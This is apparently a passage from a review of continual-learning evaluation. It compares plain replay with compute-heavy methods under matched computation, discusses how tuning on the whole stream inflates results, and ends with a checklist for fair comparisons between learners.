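Accuracy falls almost consistently as methods require more computation, and the ranking is the same at both buffer sizes. The slow methods also see fewer images, which alone might have explained their lower accuracy. Ghunaim and colleagues therefore slowed plain replay to match each competitor, giving it extra gradient steps on the groups it saw. Plain replay was still more accurate, by up to 3.5 points against the methods that require the most computation.

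Ghunaim and colleagues argue that if a company buys more hardware to run a method that needs more computation at full speed, plain replay should get the same hardware. On a stream slow enough for every method to train on all the images, RWalk beat plain replay. When plain replay used its spare time for more gradient steps, it clearly beat RWalk. With computation matched in this way, it also led PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

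These results come from one dataset, CLOC, in which Hammoud and colleagues found repeated labels. The repeated labels may inflate plain replay's lead on the fast stream, where it trained on more groups than its slower competitors. They less easily explain its lead on the slow stream, where every method trained on every group.

For classifiers on a frozen backbone, the speed of the update matters much less. In the low-shot experiment with the smaller MobileNet, NCM took 1,035 seconds and replay with 20 images per class took 1,052. Most of that time was spent on work that all the learners share, such as computing features. The differences are large when a method retrains the network or searches for the best images to store. On Tiny ImageNet, Shanbhag and colleagues' whole experiment took 0.39 hours, while BCSR took 6.8 times as long and scored lower. The 0.39 hours don't include the earlier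 training of the frozen network that selects the images.

### Tuning

Gradient-based learners have settings such as the learning rate. An experimenter who tries several settings on the whole stream and keeps the best uses information that would be unavailable when choosing settings on a device, such as how long the stream is, which classes it contains and whether they return. NCM has nothing to tune, so only the gradient-based learners benefit.

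Hayes and Kanan chose the best of four learning rates for each dataset but don't say which data they used to make the choice. Suppose they used the test images, all four rates were equally good, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the low-shot experiments of Hajizada and colleagues. With three runs per rate, the best of the four averages would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 points through luck, which is more than replay's 0.6-point lead over NCM in low-shot order. The excess would be smaller if one rate were clearly better than the rest, and it couldn't explain a gap as large as the 35.9 points between NCM and fine-tuning.

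Tuning on the start of the stream is more realistic. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) used the first 4 of 20 tasks and ran 200 trials for each method, in which the learner was also restricted to online training. Ghunaim and colleagues used the first 5% of CLOC, nearly two million photographs, and left them out of the later evaluation. But settings that work for the first 20 classes may not suit all 100, and a household robot will not have two million labelled photographs for tuning. The 2023 paper calls tuning in online continual learning an open challenge.

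None of these studies tunes the same learner both on the start of the stream and on all of it, so the size of the advantage is unknown. There is better evidence that weak baselines distort comparisons. Ghunaim and colleagues tuned plain replay properly and removed information about which user album each photograph came from. They report that PoLRS, which its designers had tested on CLOC, then did no better than plain replay. Because they made both changes at once, the separate effect of tuning is unclear.

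Their comparison has the same kind of weakness. They found the published setting for RWalk unsuitable for CLOC and raised it from 0.1 to 2, but kept the published settings for the other methods. Some of those methods might also have benefited from new settings.

### A checklist for comparing learners

- Run NCM or another order-invariant classifier on every order of the same data. If its final accuracy changes by more than a rounding error, find out why before interpreting any other result.
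- Give both learners the same backbone, and report results with random features if the pretraining data may contain the test classes.
- Count all the memory a method uses. Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that their method holds a temporary pool of new images on top of its buffer.
- Test each replay method with at least two buffer sizes, and include a simple version that divides the buffer equally among classes and fills it at random.
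- Allow the baseline as many gradient steps, replayed images and tuning trials as the new method, and say which part of the stream the tuning used.
- Average only over datasets that appear under every order in the comparison.
- Use the same permutations for both learners and report the spread, which was larger than most of the gaps between learners in Hajizada and colleagues' 2026 results for one video per class.
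- Train one model on all the same data together, as Kim and colleagues did in their 2025 benchmark, to see how much of a low score comes from the data and not from the order.
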